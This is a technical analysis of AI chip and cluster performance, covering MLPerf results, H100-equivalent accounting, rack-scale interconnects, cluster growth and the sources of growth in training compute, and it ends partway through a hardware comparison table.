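Rubin first appeared in the November 2026 round. It cut the time on DeepSeek-V3 from 8.03 minutes to 4.14, but NVIDIA (2026) lists gains of only 1.4 to 1.6× on the other six tests. Those gains are about what the 1.6× rise in 16-bit speed would give, and less than half of the 3.5× that Nvidia advertises for training. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, measured a 2.7× gain over the older GB200 on DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia forecast that Rubin racks would train a very large model with a quarter of the GPUs, which implies a gain of about 4×. No public result has come near that yet.

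Software for a new chip improves quickly, so Rubin's figures will probably rise. The GB200's lead over the H100 grew from 2.2× to 3.2× in five months. In the latest round, Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* attributes gains of 20 to 85% on Nvidia's existing hardware to software alone. But such gains also speed up the GB300, Rubin's predecessor, so Rubin has to improve faster to widen its lead.

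The tests provide little information about failures, since most of these runs finish within minutes. The results also depend on cluster size. Increasing the number of GB300s from 1,024 to 10,240 made DeepSeek-V3 training only 5.8 times as fast, while Rubin achieved 97% of the ideal speedup between 256 and 1,024 GPUs. Comparing chips in clusters of different sizes would therefore make the effect of cluster size look like a difference between the chips.

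### Counting chips in H100s

People who add up the world's AI chips need a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of the chip ÷ peak FLOP/s of an H100

The number of H100-equivalents (H100e) depends on which peak speed is used. Epoch AI's chip sales database uses the highest rating in any number format of 8 bits or more (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). By that rule, a thousand GB200 GPUs equal about 2,500 H100e.

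The H100-equivalent can work well for comparing very different chip designs. Hardwareluxx reports DeepSeek-V3 training times of 1.53 minutes on 8,192 GB300s and 1.70 minutes on 8,192 of Google's Ironwood chips, so Ironwood ran at 90% of the GB300's speed. Google rates Ironwood at 4,614 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit, 92% of the GB300's peak, so the ratio of peak speeds closely matched the ratio of training speeds.

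The H100-equivalent works less well for chips whose memory or links are out of proportion to their computing speed. The next table compares each chip's H100e value with its memory, on a scale where the H100 is 1.

| Chip | H100e, by 8-bit peak | Memory bandwidth | Memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H800 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
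| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 5.7–6.6 | 3.6 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within American export limits on arithmetic performance. It performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits but reads memory faster than an H100, at 4 TB/s. For training, the arithmetic rating is about the right measure, and a developer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100. For the single user in the example above, the H20 would produce 57 tokens a second to the H100's 48. When more users share the chip, and leaving aside the users' own data, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and the H100 is faster beyond 44. One H20 is therefore worth between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s, depending on the job.

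The H800 counts as exactly one H100e because it matches the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic and memory, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between GPUs in a server from 900 to 400 GB/s. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million H800-hours to pretrain V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens), or 35% of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. Meta also got 35% from H100s, which have the faster links.

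The match makes the H800 look better than it is, since DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits and Meta used 16. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes how the company put eight fast network adapters in each eight-GPU server to make up for the weaker links. Still, a capable team got most of an H100's value from the H800. Estimates of training compute based on a count of H800s would have been more accurate using the H100e than applying a large discount for the links.

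Amazon's Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's FLOP/s and a similar amount of memory, so You et al. count 1.5 of them as one H100e. By Amazon's ratings, it has 86% of the H100's memory bandwidth. A task limited by memory bandwidth should therefore run somewhat better on Trainium2 than the H100e figure implies if the software is equally good, which a conversion based only on specifications cannot test.

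One Rubin equals 4.0 to 17.7 H100s, depending on the precision used for the comparison. In benchmarks, the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B 4.2 times as fast as the H100, and Rubin was 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as the GB300 on other models. Multiplying these ratios gives a rough estimate of six to eight H100s per Rubin for training, a little under its 8-bit value. The GB300 counts as only 2.5 H100-equivalents, well below its measured 4.2× speedup, because the unit doesn't include 4-bit arithmetic.

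H100-equivalents can also overstate the performance of older chips. The A100 is rated at 0.32 H100e based on its 8-bit mode, which supports only integers. A developer who trains in 8-bit floating point on H100s would have to use 16-bit on an A100 and would get half the rated performance, about 0.16 H100e.

The H100e is therefore a fair measure of how much arithmetic a stock of chips could do. It also gives a reasonable first estimate of their training capacity when the chips have a similar balance of arithmetic, memory and links between them, but it is a poor guide to how many people or agents they could serve.

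### Agentic inference and the Inference Performance Index

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files and running programs, and the model needs the whole history at every step. To avoid reprocessing that history each time, the system keeps a KV cache, which stores the numbers ("keys" and "values") that attention computed for each earlier token. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers. At its maximum input of about 128,000 tokens, one user's cache takes up 68 GB at 16 bits per number, which is most of an H100's memory, and the system reads all of it for every token the model writes. Newer models store less per token, but agents' histories have grown.

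Long conversations use so much HBM that, as SemiAnalysis describes, operators move part of the cache to slower memory. They must also pass the cache between servers efficiently. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that different kinds of agents need substantially different ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and to memory size.

In November 2026, Epoch AI responded with the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which accounts for memory and the links between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on the findings, each request in the modelled workload has 262,000 tokens of history already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. By this index, one GB300 is worth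 eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of an H200.

Epoch AI then applied the index to its estimates of every AI chip sold to date. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit peak compute grew 2.6×. The 90% range for the 4.6× estimate is 4.2 to 5.1×, reflecting uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the peak compute and 73% of the agentic capacity, so they supplied about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit peak compute as the other chips.

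These are modelled capacities. The index leaves out software maturity and the quirks of individual models, and when Epoch AI tested a GB300 with the Kimi K3 model, it got about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would stay the same if every chip fell short by half. But the H200 might come closer to its modelled speed because it has had more years of tuning, and then the GB300's eightfold advantage and the 4.6× growth rate would both shrink.

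NVIDIA's own comparisons give larger gains. On a benchmark of coding agents, NVIDIA reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on the GB300 as on the H200. On an older test with fixed-length requests, it reports a lead of up to 40× in tokens per megawatt. For Rubin, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than 10× per watt in agentic inference and "up to 2x" per GPU in training. Most of these figures are maximums that the seller chose, and the coding benchmark counts only agents that get their answers quickly enough. An old chip that barely meets such a requirement can serve very few agents, which makes the ratio very large. The index's eightfold figure is a better guide to the typical gain.

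The index also changes how Blackwell and Rubin compare. Modelled agentic capacity rose 8× from the H200 to the GB300 but rises only 2.2× from the GB300 to Rubin, so Blackwell was by far the bigger step for serving agents. Rubin is the bigger step in 8-bit FLOP/s, which rose 2.5× and then 3.5× over the same two steps, so judging Blackwell by its FLOP/s underrated it by a factor of three. Rubin's gains measured so far in training are smaller than 2.2×.

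Epoch AI therefore expects the growth of agentic capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, already less than the 4.6× growth of the whole stock. As Rubin replaces Blackwell in sales, H100-equivalents per chip will rise faster than before, while the number of agents each new chip can serve will rise more slowly.

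## Servers, racks and clusters: how many chips work as one machine

At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, ten times the memory of one of the H100s that trained it. A model of that size has to run on many chips at once, so its speed depends on the connections between the chips as well as on the chips themselves. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join the GPUs inside a server or rack. The scale-out network joins those servers or racks into a cluster over InfiniBand or Ethernet. It is much slower than the scale-up links, but it can connect a hundred thousand chips or more.

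### From eight GPUs to 72

In August 2016 Jensen Huang personally delivered the first DGX-1, a computer with eight P100 GPUs, to OpenAI's office in San Francisco and wrote a dedication on its case (Fortune, 2016). NVIDIA (2016) rated the machine at 170 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, it would have taken about 56 years to do the arithmetic for training GPT-3.

Each P100 had NVLink connections to some of the other seven GPUs but not all of them. Even so, NVIDIA measured image-recognition training at about 1.4 times the speed of GPUs joined by PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer. In the DGX A100, NVIDIA (2020) put six switch chips between the eight GPUs so that any GPU could reach any other at full speed. The DGX H100 kept this all-to-all arrangement, and NVIDIA extended it to a whole rack with Blackwell.

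| System | GPUs | 16-bit peak, dense (trillion FLOP/s) | Pooled GPU memory | NVLink per GPU, both directions added | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (2016) | 8 | 170 | 128 GB | 160 GB/s | 3.2 kW |
| DGX A100 (2020) | 8 | 2,500 | 320 GB | 600 GB/s | 6.5 kW |
| DGX H100 (2022) | 8 | 7,900 | 640 GB | 900 GB/s | 10.2 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 (2024) | 72 | 180,000 | 13.4 TB | 1,800 GB/s | about 137 kW |
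| GB300 NVL72 (2025) | 72 | 180,000 | 20 TB | 1,800 GB/s | about 144 kW |

Nvidia adds the two directions together when it reports link speeds, so the H100's 900 GB/s means 450 GB/s each way. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 900 GB/s for Blackwell but counts only one direction, so Blackwell's link is twice as fast as the H100's.

The power figures for the racks come from a stock-market filing by SpaceX, whose AI business succeeded Elon Musk's xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the filing lists 210 MW for 110,000 GB200 processors and 220 MW for 110,000 GB300s. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs draws about 140 kW, 13 or 14 times as much as a DGX H100. Few server rooms could remove that much heat from one cabinet with air. Supermicro (2025) builds its version of the rack from 18 liquid-cooled trays of four GPUs each and offers a cooling unit with a capacity of 250 kW.

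The Rubin rack still has 72 GPUs. Each has 288 GB of memory, for a total of 20.7 TB. The GB300 rack has about the same amount, but the Rubin GPUs read their memory about 2.8 times as fast. Vladimir Nesov estimates the Rubin rack's power at about 225 kW.

Nvidia's product names refer to different kinds of things. A DGX is a complete computer that Nvidia sells under its own name. An HGX is the board of linked GPUs inside such a computer, and other companies buy it to build their own servers, according to the server vendor Exxact. Nvidia sold the HGX A100 with 4, 8 or 16 GPUs. The 72 in "NVL72" is the number of GPUs on one NVLink network. A SuperPOD is Nvidia's blueprint for joining many DGX systems into a cluster, so its GPUs share a scale-out network rather than one pool of memory.

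"One GPU" is ambiguous too. Nvidia counts a Blackwell package with two dies as one GPU, while Nesov counts dies. His 800,000 compute dies at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, are 400,000 GPUs by Nvidia's count. Nvidia also sells a "GB200 Superchip" with two GPUs and a CPU. SpaceXAI's 110,000 "GB200 processors" could therefore mean 139,000, 278,000 or 556,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether a processor is a die, a GPU or a Superchip. At 210 MW, each processor gets 1.9 kW, which is enough for one 1,200 W GPU and its share of the server, but not for two, so the middle figure is right. Epoch AI uses it as well.

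### Splitting a model across chips

Developers combine four ways of dividing the work, and each creates a different amount of traffic between chips. For example, if 128 H100s in 16 groups of eight hold one copy of Llama 3.1 405B and run at 35% of their 16-bit peak, they train on about 18,000 tokens a second.

**Data parallelism** gives each set of 128 GPUs a full copy of the model and trains each copy on different text. After each batch, the copies average their corrections to the parameters and all apply the average. If each copy processes 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per batch, this exchange happens every seven seconds. Each GPU sends about 25 GB each time, at 32 bits per correction. An H100's network port carries 50 GB/s each way, so the exchange takes about half a second, and the ordinary scale-out network is fast enough.

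**Pipeline parallelism** divides a model's layers into stages and gives each stage to its own group of chips. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 runs, each group of eight GPUs handles about eight layers and passes 16,384 numbers per token to the next group. This takes 0.6 GB/s for the whole group, a tiny load for the network, and the backward pass sends the same amount back. Uneven stages reduce efficiency, and stages sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

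**Tensor parallelism** cuts the matrices into pieces. Eight GPUs each compute part of the same product, then must combine the parts before any of them can start the next step. In the usual scheme they do this four times per layer, twice forward and twice backward, so each GPU sends about 33 GB/s throughout training. That would take up two-thirds of the capacity of the H100's network port, and the arithmetic units would be idle during much of the transfer. It takes up only about 7% of the H100's NVLink capacity, which is why developers keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack.

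**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each chip holds some of the experts, and in every layer the chips send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and collect the results. Any chip may need to reach any other, and the next layer cannot start until the results are back. In a GB200 rack, each GPU can send 900 GB/s to the other 71, but only 50 GB/s outside the rack. SemiAnalysis attributes the rack's lead in serving large mixture-of-experts models to this 18-fold difference, because an operator can spread the experts over dozens of chips without using the slower network. Expert parallelism also works across servers, which is how DeepSeek trained V3.

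When a model is serving users, each user's next token cannot start until the last one has passed through every layer. While one token moves through a pipeline, the other stages can work on other users' requests, which keeps the hardware busy, but each user still waits for all the stages. In a 2025 model of inference costs, Epoch AI found that network delays are a critical bottleneck for fast inference, and that the only practical reason to use a pipeline for serving is to fit a model too large for the available memory.

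### How a rack's memory limits the size of a model

Nesov used that last point to estimate the largest model that a given system can serve at a usable speed. Generating each token requires reading all or nearly all the parameters in HBM, because a rack serves many users at once and their tokens together need most of the experts. A larger model needs more racks in the pipeline, and each rack adds reading time.

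He supposes that half of the HBM holds parameters and half holds the users' KV caches. Call the time needed to read a rack's entire memory T, and the number of racks in the pipeline N. Reading the parameters takes T ÷ 2 in every rack. Reading the cache takes less, because the requests in the pipeline are spread over N racks and only one N-th of each rack's cache belongs to the group passing through. Adding up over the N racks gives

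time for one pass = N × T/2 + N × T/(2N) = (N + 1) × T/2

Nesov's target is 80 tokens a second for each user. He assumes that speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, triples the speed. One pass can therefore take up to 37.5 milliseconds. For the GB200 rack, T is about 23 milliseconds. A pass takes 35 milliseconds on two racks and 47 on three, so the limit is two racks.

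At 4 bits per parameter, half of a rack's memory holds one trillion parameters for each terabyte of the rack's total memory. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the reading times and gives the same limits as Nesov's figures.

| System | Pooled memory | Time to read all of it | Most systems in a pipeline | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion parameters |
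| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 29 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 23 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

The limit rose about twentyfold with the first Blackwell racks, then fell slightly with the GB300, which has 50% more memory but no more memory bandwidth. Rubin has the same amount of memory as the GB300 and four times the limit, entirely because of HBM4's higher bandwidth. Model size therefore depends on how quickly the chips can read their pooled memory as well as how much of it they have.

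Nesov concludes that serving hardware limited model size most in 2024. He estimates that developers had enough compute to train a mixture-of-experts model of about 4 trillion parameters, three or four times the size that H100 or H200 servers could serve at his target speed. They had to train smaller models or accept ones that were slow and expensive to serve. He estimates that the largest models of 2026 will have around 10 trillion parameters, which a GB200 or GB300 rack can hold easily.

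These limits depend heavily on the speed that users will accept. At 40 tokens a second instead of 80, three GB300 racks could work in a pipeline and the limit would triple to about 60 trillion. The limits depend just as much on the speedup from speculative decoding. In Epoch AI's model of inference, it can double the speed of large models, while Nesov assumes that it triples the speed. If it only doubles the speed, each pass must finish within 25 milliseconds to reach 80 tokens a second. The GB200 would then be limited to one rack, and a GB300 rack would have to leave almost a third of its memory empty to finish a pass in that time.

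A reader objected that operators could avoid the pipeline by spreading experts across many racks. Nesov agreed that this was possible, but every layer would then have to wait for the slower network twice, and he doubted that it could run at a good speed without raising the cost per token. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is little evidence either way, since a single Blackwell rack could hold a model many times larger. Nesov's figures look most reliable for comparing systems, and the absolute sizes could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

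### How large clusters have become

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 AI clusters that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Trends fitted to the 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened show peak 16-bit speed growing 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7×). The number of chips per cluster and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year.

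In January 2019 the fastest cluster was Summit, a scientific research machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast, which made it 57 times as fast overall. That growth of 1.9× a year is well below the fitted trend because Summit was far ahead of the machines companies used in 2019. Clusters owned by companies grew 2.7× a year, and those owned by governments and universities grew 1.9×. By 2025 the largest publicly owned machine had 22% of Colossus's speed.

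The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity, so adding a few clusters could change the exact ranking. The trend is more reliable, because one of the world's ten largest clusters is hard to hide for long.

Growth has been faster since then. Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, found that the largest single site has doubled in 8-bit peak speed every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Some of the record holders:

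| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

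Epoch AI fitted the trend to ten records up to May 2026. Extending it to late November gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which matches Colossus 2. When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1× a year, a range that includes Pilz and colleagues' 2.5×. When Pilz and colleagues counted only companies' clusters and used each chip's fastest format of 8 bits or more, as Epoch AI does, they found 3.0×, which closes most of the gap with Epoch AI's estimate.

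SpaceXAI switched on 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 by October 2025, 110,000 GB300s by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June. If all its chips are Blackwells, its current capacity corresponds to about 580,000 GPUs. Epoch AI ranks OpenAI's Abilene site second with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, followed by New Carlisle with 818,000. China is far behind on this measure. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

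Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites that were under construction when it made this forecast, at Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should reach 3.5 and 3.7 million H100-equivalents around the end of that year. That would return the computing capacity of the largest site to its trend. These projections depend on builders keeping to their schedules.

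None of these sites is necessarily a single machine. Epoch AI groups buildings less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them, and it lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one training run does not necessarily use a whole data center. Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. So the size of the biggest clusters did not limit the size of training runs through early 2025.

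### Failures and waiting

In data parallelism, every copy of the model has to finish its batch before any can start the next, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run. If each GPU stalls briefly on one step in 100,000, at least one GPU will stall on 15% of steps in a run on 16,384 GPUs, and on 63% of steps in a run on 100,000. Operators of large clusters therefore look for slow chips as well as broken ones.

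A GPU that fails outright stops the whole run. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 H100s was interrupted about every three hours, which works out to one interruption per GPU in nearly six years. Interruptions become more frequent as GPUs are added, and at the same rate per GPU, a run on 580,000 GPUs would stop about every five minutes.

To limit the loss, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume. For Llama 3.1 405B it would take up nearly 5 TB, if the developer stores each parameter at 32 bits with the two running averages that standard training methods keep for it. Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely means redoing more work after a failure. If a save takes C minutes, failures come every M minutes and the interval between saves is I, the run loses about

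share of time lost = C/I + I/(2M)

The second term accounts for the half interval of work that a failure destroys on average. The loss is smallest when I = √(2CM), and the minimum loss is √(2C/M). If each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval is 19 minutes and the run loses about 10% of its time. A run on 100,000 GPUs with a failure every half hour should save every eight minutes and would still lose 26%. To get back to 10%, the developer would have to cut the time per save to ten seconds.

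The formula leaves out the time it takes to restart after a failure. If finding the fault, replacing the server and reloading the checkpoint takes ten minutes, a run that fails every half hour loses another quarter of its time or more. To reduce this loss, it is worthwhile to continue with the remaining chips while engineers repair the broken ones, or to keep spares ready, as NVIDIA recommends for its Blackwell racks. A fault in a rack's shared links, power or cooling can take out as many as 72 GPUs at once, compared with eight when a DGX server fails.

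Large sites in 2026 still have a good deal of downtime. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw on average 60 to 80% of their power capacity, and attributes the difference to idle time and maintenance. The estimate covers all their work, including serving users, so the unused share is an upper bound on the capacity lost to training failures.

### Training across several sites

Pilz and colleagues projected that, if their trend continued, the leading cluster of 2030 would contain 2 million chips and need 9 GW of power, more than any existing industrial facility. They expected companies to avoid needing that much power at one site by spreading single training runs over several locations.

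The traffic that a form of parallelism generates determines whether it can span a long distance. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 km of optical fiber. Tensor parallelism in Llama 3.1 405B needs about 500 sequential exchanges per batch, so that distance would add at least 2.5 seconds per batch, plus the time to transmit the data. Data parallelism needs only one round of exchanges per batch, so the delay hardly matters.

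The amount of data is a bigger problem. If two sites each train many copies of the model, each site can average the corrections from its own copies and send the other a single combined set. For a model with 405 billion parameters at 32 bits each, that set is 1.6 TB. Sending it in half a second takes a link of 3.2 TB/s in each direction, or 26 trillion bits per second. Inside a cluster, the network ports of 65 H100s could carry that much. Between cities, it takes many dedicated optical channels, which are expensive, but a company spending tens of billions of dollars on the sites can easily afford them.

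In 2025 Google reported training Gemini 2.5 with synchronous data parallelism across several groups of its own accelerators in more than one data center. Developers who cannot afford the links this requires between sites can let each site take, say, ten steps before exchanging corrections, which cuts the traffic to a tenth. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more training tokens to compensate.

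Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because the chips that generate answers need to exchange data only with chips that share the same copy of the model. A distant site just has to receive updated parameters from time to time and send back text, which is very little data.

If training across sites works well, the size of the largest data center matters less than the combined size of the data centers a developer can link. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of New Carlisle, both Colossus sites and several smaller ones. It lists OpenAI as a user of Abilene and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin.

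## Better chips, more chips or longer runs: where the growth came from

Bigger clusters account for about 40% of the growth in training compute of the largest models since 2018, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Epoch AI calculated these shares from 63 models whose compute grew 4.17× a year. The shares are averages, and the split between two particular runs can differ a good deal. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, faster chips probably contributed more than extra ones.

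### How Epoch AI calculates the shares

Epoch AI began with its database of notable models and removed those made by further training an existing model. Of the rest, it kept those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and dropped any published before 2018.

The starting year matters because training compute grew faster before then. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* suggests that developers had been scaling up quickly on small GPU clusters, and that growth slowed because going much beyond 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch's researchers say they are not confident in this explanation.

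For each model, the database gives the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run, where the developer has disclosed them. A chip's speed depends on the precision used in training, which many developers leave out. In those cases Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's matrix units if it has them, and slower formats for older chips. It uses a chip's 8-bit speed only if a paper or published code shows that the developer trained in 8 bits. The database therefore lists a model trained in 8 bits on H100s at half the chip's applicable peak speed if the developer didn't disclose the precision. If this were true of every model at the recent end of a six-year trend, chip speed would have grown about 1.58× a year instead of the measured 1.41×, and utilization would be correspondingly lower.

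The researchers then plotted the logarithm of each factor against time and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives a constant yearly growth rate. To see how much the result depends on which models are in the sample, they drew 500 new samples from the same models, with repeats allowed, and refitted the lines each time. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of those fits.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Natural logarithm | Share |
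|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.525 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| The three multiplied | 3.65× | – | 1.294 | 100% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | 1.428 | – |

Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum. Suppose a developer's compute rises eightfold because its chips are twice as fast and it has four times as many. One of the three doublings comes from speed and two come from number, so speed accounts for one third of the growth and number for two thirds. In the table, 0.344 ÷ 1.294 gives 27% for chip speed. The same division gives 41% for the number of chips, but the table shows 40%, the median share across the 500 samples.

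The estimated ranges for growth in the number of chips and in run length overlap widely. If the number of chips grew 1.5× a year and run length 1.71×, longer runs would have contributed the most, so Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says only that the quantity of hardware is "likely" the most significant driver. The range for chip speed is much narrower. Chip speed contributed the least at any value in that range, unless one of the other two factors grew at a rate near the bottom of its own range.

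### Why the parts fall short of the whole

The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, while compute grew 4.17× a year. Compounded over six years, 3.65× a year gives about 2,350-fold growth and 4.17× gives about 5,260-fold, more than twice as much.

Most of the gap comes from missing data. If Epoch AI had all three factors for every model, the fitted slopes of their logarithms would add up exactly to the slope of the logarithm of their product. But a developer may name its chip and not say how long the run took, so Epoch AI had to fit each line to a somewhat different set of models. When it multiplied the factors model by model, using only models with all three, the product grew 4.27× a year, which was not statistically significantly different from 4.17×.

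This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI calculated training compute for some models from these same factors, which makes the two series almost certain to rise together.

Epoch AI found that utilization, the fourth factor, rose about 1.1× a year. Including it would raise the combined growth from 3.65× to 4.0× a year and fill the gap, but for models with complete data, the product of the other three factors already matches the growth in compute. The utilization estimate also rests on only 22 models, and its 90% interval runs from 1.0× (no change) to 1.2×. If counted, utilization would account for 7% of the growth, with an interval from 0 to 12%.

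Other evidence suggests that utilization has not kept growing by 1.1× a year. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) treats 30% as a reasonable guess when a developer reports no utilization. Four years of growth at 1.1× would have raised that to 44% by 2026. Meta's 35% with Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's 33% on Blackwell in mid-2026 are both well below that. Epoch AI was sensible to leave utilization out of its main result.

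The shares are fairly robust to the number of models included. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the top five and the top fifteen models at each date instead of the top ten, and found no statistically significant differences in the slopes or the shares. The largest shift was in the top five, where the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth, as one would expect, since a company that wants the largest model has to buy more chips than its rivals.

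Chip speed improves in jumps as new generations arrive, and a smooth curve may describe that badly. So the researchers fitted a second model in which speed stays flat and then steps up, and its estimate of yearly growth was not significantly different.

Moving the starting year back by one, to 2017, made more difference. Chip speed then grew 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×, probably because the longer period includes more of the jump to the V100. If the other two rates had stayed the same, faster chips would account for a third of the growth, about six percentage points more than with the later start.

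### What the shares leave out

Treating the 27% as the growth that would have been lost if chips had not improved assumes that developers would still have bought the same number of chips and run them for the same time.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion to spend on chips that cost $25,000 each, enough for 40,000. If the maker halves the price, the developer can buy 80,000, and Epoch AI's method attributes the whole doubling in total speed to the number of chips. If the maker instead doubles the speed at the same price, the method attributes the doubling to chip speed. Either way, the developer gets twice the total speed for the same money because the maker offered more speed per dollar.

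For a given budget, the number of chips drops out of the calculation altogether:

total peak FLOP/s = budget ÷ price per chip × FLOP/s per chip = budget × FLOP/s per dollar

How much of the growth is attributed to more chips and how much to faster ones depends partly on how the maker divides its silicon into products. Each Nvidia Blackwell GPU contains two dies and counts as one faster chip, but the same silicon would have counted as two chips if Nvidia had sold the dies separately.

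According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year and the cost of training them 3.5× a year, so a dollar has bought about 1.43× as much computation each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for 22%. The 1.43× rate is close to the 1.38× a year (0.14 orders of magnitude) that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used to calculate how fast a developer's hardware loses value.

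The two accounts agree better than one might expect. In the first, more chips and longer runs make up 73% of the growth, and developers get both mostly by spending more. About three quarters of the growth therefore came from higher spending and about a quarter from hardware that does more for the money. This split assumes that developers would have spent as much on hardware that never improved, which cannot be determined from the shares.

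Developers also do not adopt each new chip immediately, so the speed of the chips used in training can grow more slowly than that of the newest chips on sale. A study by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, found that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 1.62× a year. The chips used to train the 63 models Epoch AI studied improved 1.41× a year. Part of the difference must come from companies that kept training on chips they already owned.

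### If chips had stopped improving at the A100

One way to see what faster chips contributed is to take them away. Suppose that Nvidia had never improved on the A100 of 2020, and that a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is around the size of the largest runs of 2026. Assume a run of 100 days and a utilization of 35%, the same as Llama 3.1's. Each A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so in that time it performs

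312 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

and the developer needs 10²⁷ ÷ (9.4 × 10²⁰), or about 1.06 million of them. The table compares this with the chips that Nvidia did go on to make, under the same assumptions. Power is the rated maximum for complete servers or racks, without cooling.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 1,060,000 | 860 MW |
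| H100 | 989 | 334,000 | 430 MW |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 132,000 | 250 MW |

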